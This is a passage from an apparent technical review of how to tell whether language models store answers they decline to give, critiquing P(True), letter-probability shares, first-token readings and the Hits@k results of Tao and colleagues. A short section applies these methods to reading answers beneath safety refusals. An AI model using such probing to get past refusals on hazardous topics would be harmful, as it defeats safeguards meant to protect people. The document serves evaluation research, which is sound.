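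Measuring P(True), like offering lettered options, puts the correct answer in the prompt, which a test of stored knowledge should normally avoid. The prompt doesn't indicate that the answer is correct, so the model still has to distinguish it from wrong ones, but recognizing an answer is usually easier than recalling it. A high P(True) for Olympia is little evidence that the model knows the answer unless Seattle and Spokane score lower.

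*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared P(True) with both kinds of likelihood, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The candidate answers came mostly from the models' own replies. Each score was judged by pairing every correct candidate with every incorrect one for the same question and counting how often the correct one scored higher. P(True) did best in all 12 combinations of model and question type.

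One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which makes the question harder. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Likelihood | Length-normalised | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 |
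| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

"BMW Group" is much less likely than "Volvo" but scores higher after length normalisation because it has more tokens. "Volvo Buses" has almost no chance of appearing in a reply, yet it ties with a wrong answer for the highest P(True). Four of the six candidates have a P(True) above 0.9. A tester who had checked only "BMW" would have seen a P(True) of 0.941 and might have taken it as a sign of high model confidence.

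A mid-range P(True) is also hard to interpret. When Kadavath and colleagues included no worked examples in the prompt, the score was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% for the models' own answers. Adding examples improved calibration.

The tester also has to read the probability of the label that the model would actually write. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that lm-polygraph, an open-source library of confidence measures, can read the wrong one. Its prompt offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the library reads the probability of the word "True". But three Qwen3 models usually put a letter or a bracketed label first. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 0.00000005.

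The library's score was no better than chance at separating the models' right answers from their wrong ones. Its average AUROC was 0.503 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and 0.473 on TriviaQA. When Guo and colleagues divided the probability of "True" by the sum for "True" and "False", the AUROC rose to 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on TriviaQA. This is probably because the raw score varies with the combined probability of the two words, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. The division removes that variation, just as the option share removes the effect of the refusal. The improvement also shows that a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be informative.

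### One answer in several forms

All five scores can be wrong if the tester looks for a different form of the answer from the one the model would write. One risk is that different answers share their first tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) adds up the first-token probabilities of all the accepted forms of an answer, but "Adam" can begin both "Adam Smith" and "Adam Lambert". Even two tokens may not be enough to distinguish answers, since "George Washington" also begins "George Washington Carver".

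A high combined probability for the answer options is useful only if the options begin with different tokens. Guo and colleagues tested a rating prompt with five options, which had a combined probability of 0.0000126 on Qwen3-4B. Adding a space before each option raised this to 0.994, but the space became the first token of all five, so the score could no longer distinguish them.

Synonyms cause the reverse problem, because they split the probability of one answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC". If the tester lists only "computer", the probability of "PC" is not counted, and a wrong answer may score higher. The researchers adjust each option's score for how likely that option is for the task in general, which also reduces the advantage of common words. On a question about state capitals, this would lower the score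 of "Seattle" if the model tends to write it whatever the state.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which synonyms can't change which option scores highest. The probability outside the listed options must be smaller than the gap between the top two. In the Washington example, the gap between "C" and "A" is 0.016 and the probability outside the options is 0.971, so the condition fails. It will fail for nearly any question that a model is about to refuse. Most of the 0.971 belongs to refusals rather than other forms of an answer, but the condition counts both.

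Showing the model lettered options avoids most of the trouble with synonyms, and Kadavath and colleagues considered visible options crucial for good calibration. But "C", "c" and " C" with a leading space are usually different tokens. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many cases where adding up such variants changed the top answer. For example, if "B" has a probability of 0.012, "A" 0.010, "a" 0.006 and "b" 0.001, then "B" is the most likely single token, but option A has a total of 0.016 and option B only 0.013. The tester has to convert logprobs to probabilities before adding them.

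The leading space affects measured accuracy. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 open models on prompts ending in "Answer:". Reading the answer letter together with its space gave higher accuracy on MMLU for every model. The gains were less than 2.5 percentage points, but they changed which model came first. The largest difference, more than 11 points, was for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations.

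Capitalization can matter much more. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) describes Gemma3 writing "No" while giving the lowercase "no" very little probability. When the researchers started the reply with a neutral stem, "The answer is", on 90 examples, the median combined probability of the two candidate answers rose from 0.00000003 to 0.595. A low answer probability can therefore reflect a formatting mistake rather than a refusal.

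### Preferred letters and positions

Models also favour certain letters regardless of the question. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found this in 20 models. In one test of 1,000 MMLU questions, each letter was the correct answer 250 times. Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured C, choosing it 32.3% of the time. On the full benchmark, moving every correct answer to A raised Llama-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

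A model may favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. To separate the two, the researchers first shuffled the letters so that "B", for instance, could label any position. They measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the letters of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, shuffling barely changed this, from 5.5 to 5.1 percentage points. When they removed the letters and asked for the text of the option, it fell to 1.0, so most of this model's bias was towards letters. Some other models also had a clear position bias, with no consistent pattern.

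This matters for the Washington example because "C" might lead for reasons unrelated to Olympia. The simplest remedy is to repeat the question with the options in different orders and average the results:

score(*o*) = (1/*n*) Σ *p*(the letter attached to option *o*), over *n* orderings

Zheng and colleagues used as many orderings as there are options, so that each option appeared once with each letter. With four options, this takes four requests and no prompt scoring. If the model declines to answer, it makes sense to average the option shares instead of the raw probabilities, because the refusal probability may differ between orderings.

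A method called PriDe needs less computation. It estimates the model's general preference for each letter from a small number of questions, then divides the letter probabilities on the remaining questions by those preferences. Suppose the model in the example has a preference of 0.4 for "C" and 0.2 for each other letter. Dividing the four probabilities by these preferences and rescaling them lowers Olympia's share from 0.69 to 0.53. Olympia still leads, but a model with these preferences would give "C" a share of 0.4 even if it had never learned the capital.

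### Does the likeliest letter match the written answer?

Even with these corrections, the most likely letter at the first position may not be the answer the model would give in a full reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two differ in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, and presented each question with its options in ten different orders. For each reply, they compared the most likely option at the first token with the choice in the text, which a trained classifier identified with 99% accuracy.

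On the survey questions, the first-token method and the written answers disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat. The rate fell with model size, to 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals accounted for many of the mismatches, as Llama2-7b-Chat declined up to about half of the survey questions, but a considerable number had other causes, including the format of the prompt. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method picked "C" about 85% of the time for the 70B version, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

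On MMLU, the mismatch between first-token and written answers was 51.4% for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.2% for the 70B model. The first-token method also underestimated the smaller model's accuracy, at 34.9% compared with 41.0% for its written answers. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero there, but the first-token method still produced a score.

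Wang and colleagues count it as an error in the first-token method when a model refuses in its text but its first-token probabilities favor one answer letter. A tester looking for withheld knowledge is interested in that difference. The other mismatches are more worrying for such a tester, because they show that the most probable letter can differ from the model's answer even when the model does answer.

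A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that the answer letter sometimes comes after the first token. Llama 2 always started with a space, and Gemma usually wrote "Answer:" before the letter. Reading the second or third token instead made the first-token method slightly more consistent when the researchers changed the question's wording or the order of its options, but the written answers were still more consistent. Gemma-7B's mismatch rate on MMLU was 56.8%.

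Somewhat newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, measured how often the most likely first token on MMLU was an option letter. The rate was 85.9% for Qwen-2-7B but only 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7% for Phi-4. The rest may include openings such as "I believe the answer is A". Even a letter can mislead, because the first "A" in "A possible answer could be C" is an article. Prefilling the response with a neutral answer stem raised the rates to 97.0%, 99.3% and 41.2%, respectively.

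In the same experiment, Cappelletti and colleagues also measured accuracy by taking the most likely letter as the answer and ignoring all other tokens. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 63.1% of MMLU questions and Phi-4 on 76.4%, where guessing would give about 25%. So the letter probabilities reflected a good deal of knowledge, even though both models were usually more likely to start with something else. This is the best support here for using the option share on a declined question, although these models were mostly about to answer in another format, not to refuse.

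The same method worked poorly for Gemma-2-9B, which scored only 33.9%. An added instruction to answer only with one of the options raised this to 70.2%, and the answer stem raised it to 72.1%. The model could therefore identify most of the correct answers, but its letter probabilities at the original position barely reflected this. The same instruction lowered Mistral-Nemo's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%.

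In 2026, Guo and colleagues found a case where the share was useless. They showed each model a multiple-choice question and a short note, and asked how many out of 100 readers who had only the note would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The multiple-choice question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and three Qwen3 models nearly always followed that instruction first. On Qwen3-4B, the five permitted numbers had a median combined probability of about 3 in a quadrillion.

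The forecast from rescaling those five probabilities predicted the reader's success no better than chance, with an average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.493. A neutral stem raised the average AUC to 0.615, but the forecasts still had a slightly larger squared error than predicting 50% every time.

The size of the mismatch in *My Answer is C* was specific to its models and prompts, but the underlying problem has persisted in newer models. Option shares are sometimes informative even when coverage is low. On Qwen3, the shares of "True" and "False" worked well although the two words had almost no probability, while the shares of the five numbers did not work well. Guo and colleagues treat a median coverage below 0.5 as a warning sign, but coverage will nearly always be below that when a model is about to refuse. A more useful check is to measure how often the option with the largest share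 is correct on questions with known answers that the model declines in the same way.

Most of this evidence comes from open models, and Guo and colleagues note that their measurements don't cover models available only through an API. For GPT-4o, *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, reports that the option letters were consistently among the 20 tokens returned. The model was willing to answer those questions, so the letters could still be missing from the returned tokens when it refuses.

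## How often does the correct answer rank high when a model says it is unsure?

Tao, Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether correct answers tend to rank high when a model withholds them, in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026). They claim that models often hold the correct answer even when they answer wrongly or say "unsure". In their opening example, a model asked for the capital of Washington state writes "Seattle" but gives "Olympia" a high probability.

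### The questions and the prompt

The researchers used nine models with public weights, so they could read every logit, not just the top 20. Five were Llama models (Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion), three were Qwen2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and one was Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model always output its most likely next token.

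The questions came from a benchmark that Sun, Xu and colleagues built from public databases (*Head-to-Tail*, 2023). Tao and colleagues used three parts of it, which in the original benchmark have 9,132 general questions from DBpedia (a database drawn from Wikipedia), 3,093 film questions from IMDb and 3,000 book questions from Goodreads. Each question asks for one attribute of one person, place or thing, such as the author of a book. Sun and colleagues left out attributes that change over time.

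They also sorted the questions by popularity. They ranked the entities in each database by views or votes, or by the number of recorded facts if those counts were unavailable, and split the ranking into three groups that each held a third of the total popularity. The top group, the "head", therefore contains only 1.3% of the entities in DBpedia, while the bottom group, the "tail", contains 82.9%. Tao and colleagues describe the head as the top 10%, which does not match these figures. Each group supplies the same number of questions.

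The prompt told the model to answer in as few words as possible and to say "unsure" if it didn't know. It then gave two worked examples, a question about the capital of China answered "Beijing" and one about the capital of an invented country answered "unsure". This format suits the purpose because "unsure" and a short answer are alternatives for the same position in the reply.

### How often the answer made the list

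Tao and colleagues propose a measure called Hits@k. It is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the *k* likeliest tokens:

Hits@k = (questions with the answer in the top *k*) / *N*

These are their results for Llama3-8B on the DBpedia questions, in percent:

| *k* | Most popular (head) | Middle (torso) | Least popular (tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 36.9 |
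| 10 | 61.3 | 55.6 | 49.5 |
| 50 | 83.4 | 79.6 | 76.6 |
| 100 | 90.5 | 88.1 | 87.1 |

The paper's text differs slightly from this table, which comes from its appendix and main results. The text gives 57.9% for Llama3-8B at *k* = 5, which matches none of the three groups. The larger Llama3-70B scored 57.8% on the head. The text also puts all three groups above 80% at *k* = 50, but in the table only the head is above 80%.

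The table may overstate how often a tester would see the correct answer, because *N* includes questions that the model tried to answer and the rule for finding "the correct answer" in the list was very loose. A hosted model that returned 20 tokens would fall somewhere between the second and third rows, so by the table's figures the answer to a popular question would be visible well over half the time.

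### Which questions are in the denominator?

Tao and colleagues don't define *N* exactly, but it appears to include every question in the group, not only those the model answered with "unsure". Their Hits@1 of 17.2% for Llama3-8B on DBpedia suggests this. When a model outputs "unsure", its top-ranked token is the start of that word, which will rarely match the answer, so nearly all of the 17.2% must come from questions where the model output something else.

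Hits@k mixes correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so anyone testing abstentions has to separate them. The published numbers allow a rough lower bound on the hit rate for abstentions. More than half of Llama3-8B's replies to DBpedia questions were what Tao and colleagues call uninformative, meaning that the model said "unsure", wrote nothing or repeated itself. Suppose the share was exactly half. At *k* = 100, 9.5% of the popular questions were misses. Even if every miss fell among the uninformative replies, 81% of those replies would still be hits (40.5 of 50 percentage points).

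At *k* = 5, the same reasoning establishes almost nothing, because the misses make up 51.7% of the questions, enough to account for every uninformative reply. The 48.3% figure is therefore compatible with a hit rate near zero in the cases where the model declined. The minimum hit rate in those cases is 23% at *k* = 10 and 67% at *k* = 50. The paper's results therefore provide the least information about abstentions for the short lists, where a hit is good evidence of knowledge.

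### Three letters in common

Many answers span several tokens, so Tao and colleagues could not look for the whole answer in the list. Instead, they counted a hit if any of the top *k* tokens shared at least three consecutive characters with the correct answer. For example, the token "Olymp" would correctly count as a hit for Olympia.

The rule is much weaker for long answers. One of Sun and colleagues' open-domain questions asks for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. The answer, Churchill College, Cambridge, contains 26 different three-character runs, so "College", "Camb", "Hill" or "Will" would each count as a hit. GPT-4 wrongly answered "Balliol College", and a model that made the same mistake could easily have "College" among its hundred most likely tokens.

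A model can also score some hits just by recognizing what kind of answer is needed. Another question in the benchmark is about the profession of a man who worked on the film *John Carter*. The correct answer is "visual effects", and GPT-4 answered "actor". A hundred tokens can include most of the common jobs in film, so a model could score a hit without having read about the man.

How much of Hits@100 could be luck? Tao and colleagues report no chance rate, but an invented one shows how the length of the list matters. Suppose each token had a 2% chance of sharing three characters with the answer, independently of the others. The chance of at least one match in *k* tokens would be

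1 − 0.98^*k*

The chance of at least one match is 10% for *k* = 5, 18% for *k* = 10, 64% for *k* = 50 and 87% for *k* = 100. A model with no knowledge of the facts would therefore come close to Llama3-8B's score at *k* = 100 but fall far short of it at *k* = 5. The true chance rates could be quite different, because real tokens are not independent and the most likely ones will match more often because they suit the question. Testing a control model that had never learned the facts would give the true rates.

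Several of the published results look more like luck than knowledge. Here are the scores on the popular DBpedia questions for all nine models, with the share of questions each answered correctly, first when it could say "unsure" and then when the researchers set "unsure" aside (all in percent):

| Model | Hits@100 | Correct, "unsure" allowed | Correct, "unsure" set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 70.9 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
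| Llama2-70B | 70.5 | 16.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 90.5 | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 92.1 | 11.2 | 23.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 89.9 | 8.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 75.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 87.1 | 3.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.1 | 17.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.8 | 16.5 | 16.7 |

Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model, had a hit on 75.3% of the questions, a higher share than Llama2-70B. But it answered at most 2.4% correctly, compared with 18.3% for Llama2-70B. It is hard to believe that the smaller model stored more of the answers but produced almost none of them.

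On popular books, Hits@100 was 67.8% for Llama3-8B but only 44.2% for Llama3-70B. The larger model is unlikely to have stored far fewer facts about books than the smaller one from the same family, so Hits@100 probably doesn't track stored facts.

Vocabulary size may explain part of this pattern. Llama 2 and this version of Mistral have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, while Llama 3 has about 128,000 and Qwen2 about 150,000. A larger vocabulary contains more whole words and long fragments, which are more likely to share three characters with an answer. On the popular DBpedia questions, the three models with small vocabularies scored between 70.5% and 73.8%, and the six with large ones scored between 75.3% and 92.1%. Tao and colleagues attribute the higher scores of newer models to broader training data. That may also be true, but most of the newer models have larger vocabularies too, so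 these results can't separate the two explanations.

Popularity offers another check, because models know less about obscure subjects. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on the DBpedia questions fell from 47.6% for the most popular subjects to 27.3% for the least popular. For Llama3-8B, the share of correct answers fell from 9.8% to 5.1%, but Hits@100 fell only from 90.5% to 87.1%. Tao and colleagues conclude that models keep knowledge of obscure facts but fail to express it, though a high rate of lucky matches would also keep Hits@100 nearly flat. Hits@5 fell more, from 48.3% to 36.9%, which is consistent with shorter lists containing fewer accidental matches, but scores close to 100% also have less room to differ.

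### The authors' reasons for calling it knowledge

Tao and colleagues anticipate the objection that Hits@k picks up superficial overlaps between tokens. They announce three observations against it but number only two. First, the gap between Hits@k and accuracy appears across different subjects. Second, Hits@k ranks the models differently from accuracy, which they take as a sign that it measures a basic internal property. In the same sentence, they also claim to have proved that the tokens represent usable knowledge. This seems to be what remains of a third reason, the experiment in which they set "unsure" aside.

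The first two reasons are weak. Lucky matches would also occur in every subject, because the matching rule is the same for all of them. A different ranking shows only that Hits@k measures something other than accuracy, and differences in token length between models would be enough to change the ranking.

The third reason is much better, because it requires the model to produce the answer. In two of the cases Tao and colleagues print, Llama3-8B said "unsure" and the correct answer, or a piece of it, was the second most likely token. In a third case, the model wrote a blank and the answer ranked third. If such cases are common, a model that cannot say "unsure" should often answer correctly.

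### What happened when "unsure" was set aside

In the recovery test, the researchers filtered out the tokens for "unsure" and let the model continue from its next informative token. The last two columns of the table above show the results. Llama3-70B improved most, from 11.2% to 23.0%. Mistral-7B barely changed, from 16.5% to 16.7%.

Tao and colleagues label these figures recovery rates from "unsure" responses, but the percentages must again refer to all the questions, because the first column would be zero if it covered only "unsure" responses. The result for Llama3-70B therefore means that an extra 11.8 questions in every hundred received a correct answer, not that the model knew 23% of the answers it had declined to give.

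The test is stricter than Hits@100 because it gives the model one candidate instead of a hundred and requires it to complete the answer, while Hits@100 requires only three matching characters. More than half of Llama3-8B's replies had been uninformative, and its accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points, so the filter turned fewer than 8% of those replies into correct answers. By the bound above, at least 81% of the same replies counted as hits at *k* = 100.

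Some of that gap could be real knowledge that the test missed. The correct answer may have ranked third or tenth among the candidates, so the model never wrote it. Gekhman and colleagues found questions where a model failed to produce the answer in 1,000 attempts, although a ranking based on its internal states put that answer above every wrong candidate. But a plausible guess would also rank around third or tenth, so rank alone can't show how much of the gap is knowledge.

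Setting "unsure" aside helped more on popular questions than on obscure ones, as expected if the recovered answers reflect knowledge. For Llama3-70B on DBpedia, the share of correct answers rose by 11.8 points on popular questions, 9.4 on the middle group and 6.7 on obscure ones. On films, the gains were 6.3, 5.4 and 0.6 points. Nearly half of the obscure film questions (49.1%) were hits at *k* = 100, but setting "unsure" aside raised the share of correct answers only from 4.3% to 4.9%.

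Llama3-70B is also the clearest example of abstention masking a model's knowledge. It scored 11.2% when it could say "unsure", below the older Llama2-70B's 16.0%, but 23.0% with "unsure" set aside, above Llama2-70B's 18.3%. A tester who looked only at the replies would have wrongly ranked Llama2-70B higher.

The results don't include a count of the new wrong answers. A model that can no longer abstain has to guess, and some of its guesses will be right. If Llama3-70B was right in half of its newly attempted answers, it had been withholding many correct answers, but if it was right in only one out of ten, "unsure" was usually accurate.

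Sun and colleagues replaced the easy example in ChatGPT's prompt with one built from the same template as the question, which made ChatGPT abstain less. On the most popular questions, its correct answers rose from 29.4% to 38.3% and its wrong answers from 17.2% to 24.7%, so about 54% of the additional answers were correct (8.9 out of 16.4 points). On the least popular questions, about 38% of the additional answers were correct.

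Those shares are high for questions without multiple-choice options, and they suggest that ChatGPT had been declining many questions it could answer. The new example may also have raised the shares by making clearer what kind of answer was expected. Sun and colleagues suspect that the example raised the model's confidence.

### From "unsure" to safety refusals

All of this concerns abstentions on harmless facts. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured how high the correct answer ranks when a model refuses for safety reasons. The closest studies, such as *Refusal-Gated Decoding* and Lu and colleagues' work, measure the words of the refusal instead.

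The recovery test shows that a model can rank a declining word first and a correct answer just below it, regardless of why it declines. The objection to the matching rule also applies to safety refusals, because a tester who accepts fragments of an answer in a long list will find them whether or not the model knows the answer.

The percentages may not apply to safety refusals. "Unsure" responses occur mainly on questions where the model has learned little, whereas a sensitive topic can trigger a safety refusal on facts the model has learned well. In that case, the correct answer would stand out more clearly from the wrong ones. But a trained refusal can also push a short answer off the list, and no one has measured which effect is larger.

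When Son and colleagues trained models to give safety refusals first and abstentions second, the models lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy, but the reverse order preserved both. Where a declined answer ranks may therefore depend on how the developer taught the model to decline, which outsiders rarely know.

The models in the test may not have had much training of this sort. Of the nine, only Mistral has "Instruct" in the name that Tao and colleagues give. If the others were base models, they may have said "unsure" partly because one of the two examples in the prompt did, and a copied word is easier to set aside than a trained habit. Mistral was one of the models that gained least, but one model is weak evidence, and it may have gained less because it said "unsure" less often.

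All nine models date from 2023 and 2024. More recently, *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) reports that frontier models encode nearly all the facts tested but struggle to recall many of them. The paper studies why models get facts wrong, and failing to recall a fact is different from withholding it. If its findings are right, a newer model that refuses a question about a well-documented fact probably has the fact stored, but it is uncertain whether the fact would show up among the first tokens.

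## When does a high-ranked answer show knowledge and not a guess?

A model that never learned a fact can still rank the correct answer high. Tao and colleagues' loose matching rule produced some false hits, which a stricter rule would remove. Guessing is harder to rule out, because a good guess puts the exact answer at the top of the list, just as stored knowledge would.

### How a model can guess well

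A model may guess correctly because some answers are common. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___". BERT's top prediction was right 30.4% of the time on LAMA, a widely used set of such sentences. But averaged across types of fact, the five most common answers are correct for 48% of the sentences in LAMA.

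The researchers then built a set with the same types of fact in which every answer was correct equally often. The five most common answers covered only 8% of the sentences, but BERT's five most common predictions still covered 52%, and its score fell to 16.5%. Part of the fall may be due to obscure answers, which are more common in an evenly spread set. But when Cao and colleagues removed the subject, leaving "___ was born in ___", BERT still predicted much the same places. When tested on where people had worked, BERT was even right more often with the wording "was born in" than with "used to work in" (40.3% against 11.0%), because the places it tended to predict after "was born in" happened to match the answers in LAMA.

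Today's hosted models are much larger than BERT and have learned far more facts. But when one hasn't learned a fact, a common answer is still a sensible guess.

The type of question can also limit the number of possible answers. Gekhman and colleagues class questions about capital cities as easy to guess because there are only about 200 national capitals, while a question about someone's spouse has billions of possible answers.

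A model can sometimes guess the answer from a clue in the question. *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (Dong, Xu et al., 2023) gives the example of the actor Jean Marais. A model asked for his native language can answer "French" because his name looks French, even if it has learned nothing about him.

Multiple-choice options add clues to the correct answer. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of four-option biology questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of its questions right, compared with 25% for random choice.

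### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues base their definition of knowledge on the pairwise count that they used to compare scores. For one phrasing *q* of a question, each pair joins a correct answer to a plausible wrong answer of the same type:

*K*_q = (pairs with the correct answer ahead) / (all pairs)

They then average over all the ways of phrasing the question:

*K* = average of *K*_q over all paraphrases

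A model fully knows the fact (*K*\* = 1) only if it orders every pair correctly for every phrasing. The definition works with any score, including the answer likelihood and P(True), so a model can know a fact according to one score but not another.

The likelihoods in this example are invented. Phrasing 1 is "What is the capital of Washington state?" and phrasing 2 is "Which city is Washington state's seat of government?"

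| Answer | Correct? | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | Yes | 0.0080 | 0.0050 |
| the city of Olympia | Yes | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| Seattle | No | 0.0040 | 0.0060 |
| Spokane | No | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Tacoma | No | 0.0005 | 0.0008 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

*K* is the average of 0.67 and 0.33, which is 0.50, and *K*\* is 0. Most of the errors come from "the city of Olympia", which a model would rarely write even if it knew the answer. Counting only "Olympia" gives 3 of 3 and 2 of 3, so *K* rises to 0.83. Gekhman and colleagues include alternative forms because a model that knows the answer should recognise all of them. This is a fair test when answers are scored by P(True), but a harsh one when they are scored by plain likelihood.

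Like the option share, *K* stays the same if a refusal lowers all the likelihoods by the same factor, so it suits declined questions. But it doesn't by itself separate knowledge from guessing. Ordering the answers at random would average 0.5, but real guesses aren't random. A model that knows nothing about state capitals and ranks cities by size would score 0 on Olympia, the smallest of the four cities, and 1 on Phoenix, Arizona's capital and largest city. Facts like Olympia, where the obvious guess is wrong, are therefore much better tests.

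### Controls for guessing

Each of the usual controls deals with a different kind of guess:

| Control | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Foils of the same type | Credit for recognising the kind of answer needed | A preference for famous names |
| Shuffled options | Preferences for a letter or position | Clues in the options' wording |
| Options without the question | Clues in the options | Clues in the question |
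| Neutral-prompt correction | Preferences for common answers | Clues in the question |
| Invented facts | Faults in the test itself | Clues found only in real questions |
| Matched questions answered openly | Doubt about whether the score detects known facts | Differences between declined and answered facts |
| Control model | Every kind of guess that the control model shares | Differences in ability between the models |

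A foil is a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) counts a model as knowing a fact if the correct answer has a higher probability, over all its tokens, than each of *M* foils. If a guessing model were equally likely to rank any candidate first, the correct answer would come first 1 time in *M* + 1, or 1% of the time with 99 foils.

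Candidate answers are rarely equally plausible. Gekhman and colleagues warn that randomly chosen wrong answers may be so clearly wrong that any score ranks them last, so they used the models' own replies instead. In the Volvo B58 example, all three scores ranked "Volvo" above "BMW engines" but below "BMW", so a tester who compared "Volvo" with only one of these wrong answers could reach a different verdict depending on which one they chose.

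A model that declines to answer produces few wrong answers to compare with the correct one. The tester could instead collect wrong answers from other models and choose those that match the correct answer in length and fame.

**Shuffled options.** Averaging over different orders of the options removes a model's preference for one letter. That preference can be extreme. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) reports that 17 models, or 65% of those tested, mostly or only chose "A" when the letter with the highest first-token probability was taken as the answer.

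**Options without the question.** To test how much the options alone reveal about the answer, the tester can show them without the question and ask for the best one. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that in 11 of 12 cases, models did significantly better this way than by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test on 12 newer models, all of which scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

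One of the researchers' questions asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the options and chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

However, a model that scores well when it sees only the options may still know the answers. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 written chains of reasoning by strategy and found that models often recalled facts about the options or worked out what the question must have been. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its version matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Discarding every question that a model can answer from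 the options would therefore discard some that it answers from knowledge.

*BenchMarker* (2026) supports this concern. When given the full question, models were much more accurate on items they could also answer from the options alone than on other items, as expected if they had learned the subject. But clues in the options can also be enough to pick the right answer without that knowledge. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a small, older text classifier trained on options without questions. On some benchmarks it scored better than chance on new items, though it is very unlikely to have learned the facts.

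**Neutral-prompt correction.** This control asks how much the question raises an answer's likelihood. Holtzman and colleagues divide the answer's likelihood after the question by its likelihood after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". With log-probabilities, the division becomes a subtraction:

score(*a*) = ln *P*(*a* | question) − ln *P*(*a* | neutral prompt)

In an invented example, "Seattle" has a likelihood of 0.012 after the question about Washington and 0.010 after the neutral prompt, while "Olympia" has 0.008 and 0.001. Seattle's score is 0.18 and Olympia's is 2.08. Seattle is the more likely answer, but the question made it only a fifth more likely than it was after the neutral prompt, and made Olympia eight times as likely.

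If the model refuses the question but not the neutral prompt, all the corrected scores fall by about the same amount, so both scores in the example could easily be negative. The difference between them is still meaningful, but whether either score is above or below zero is not.

The correction can also lower accuracy. For the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on the easier part of ARC from 73.5% to 63.3%. An answer that is very unlikely after the neutral prompt can get a high score from a small increase in likelihood, so it makes sense to report the ranking both with and without the correction.

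Holtzman and colleagues also used the neutral prompt on its own, choosing the answer the model rated most likely without the question. On a set of yes/no questions, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters was right 62.2% of the time this way, but only 58.5% of the time with the question included. A tester who saw only the 58.5% might have interpreted it as evidence of a little knowledge.

Dong and colleagues extend the idea by making two comparisons. One leaves out what the question asks about the subject, and the other leaves out the subject. For the fact that Shakespeare's occupation was playwright, their measure is

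KaRR = √( *P*(playwright | Shakespeare, occupation) / *P*(playwright | Shakespeare) × *P*(playwright | Shakespeare, occupation) / *P*(playwright | occupation) )

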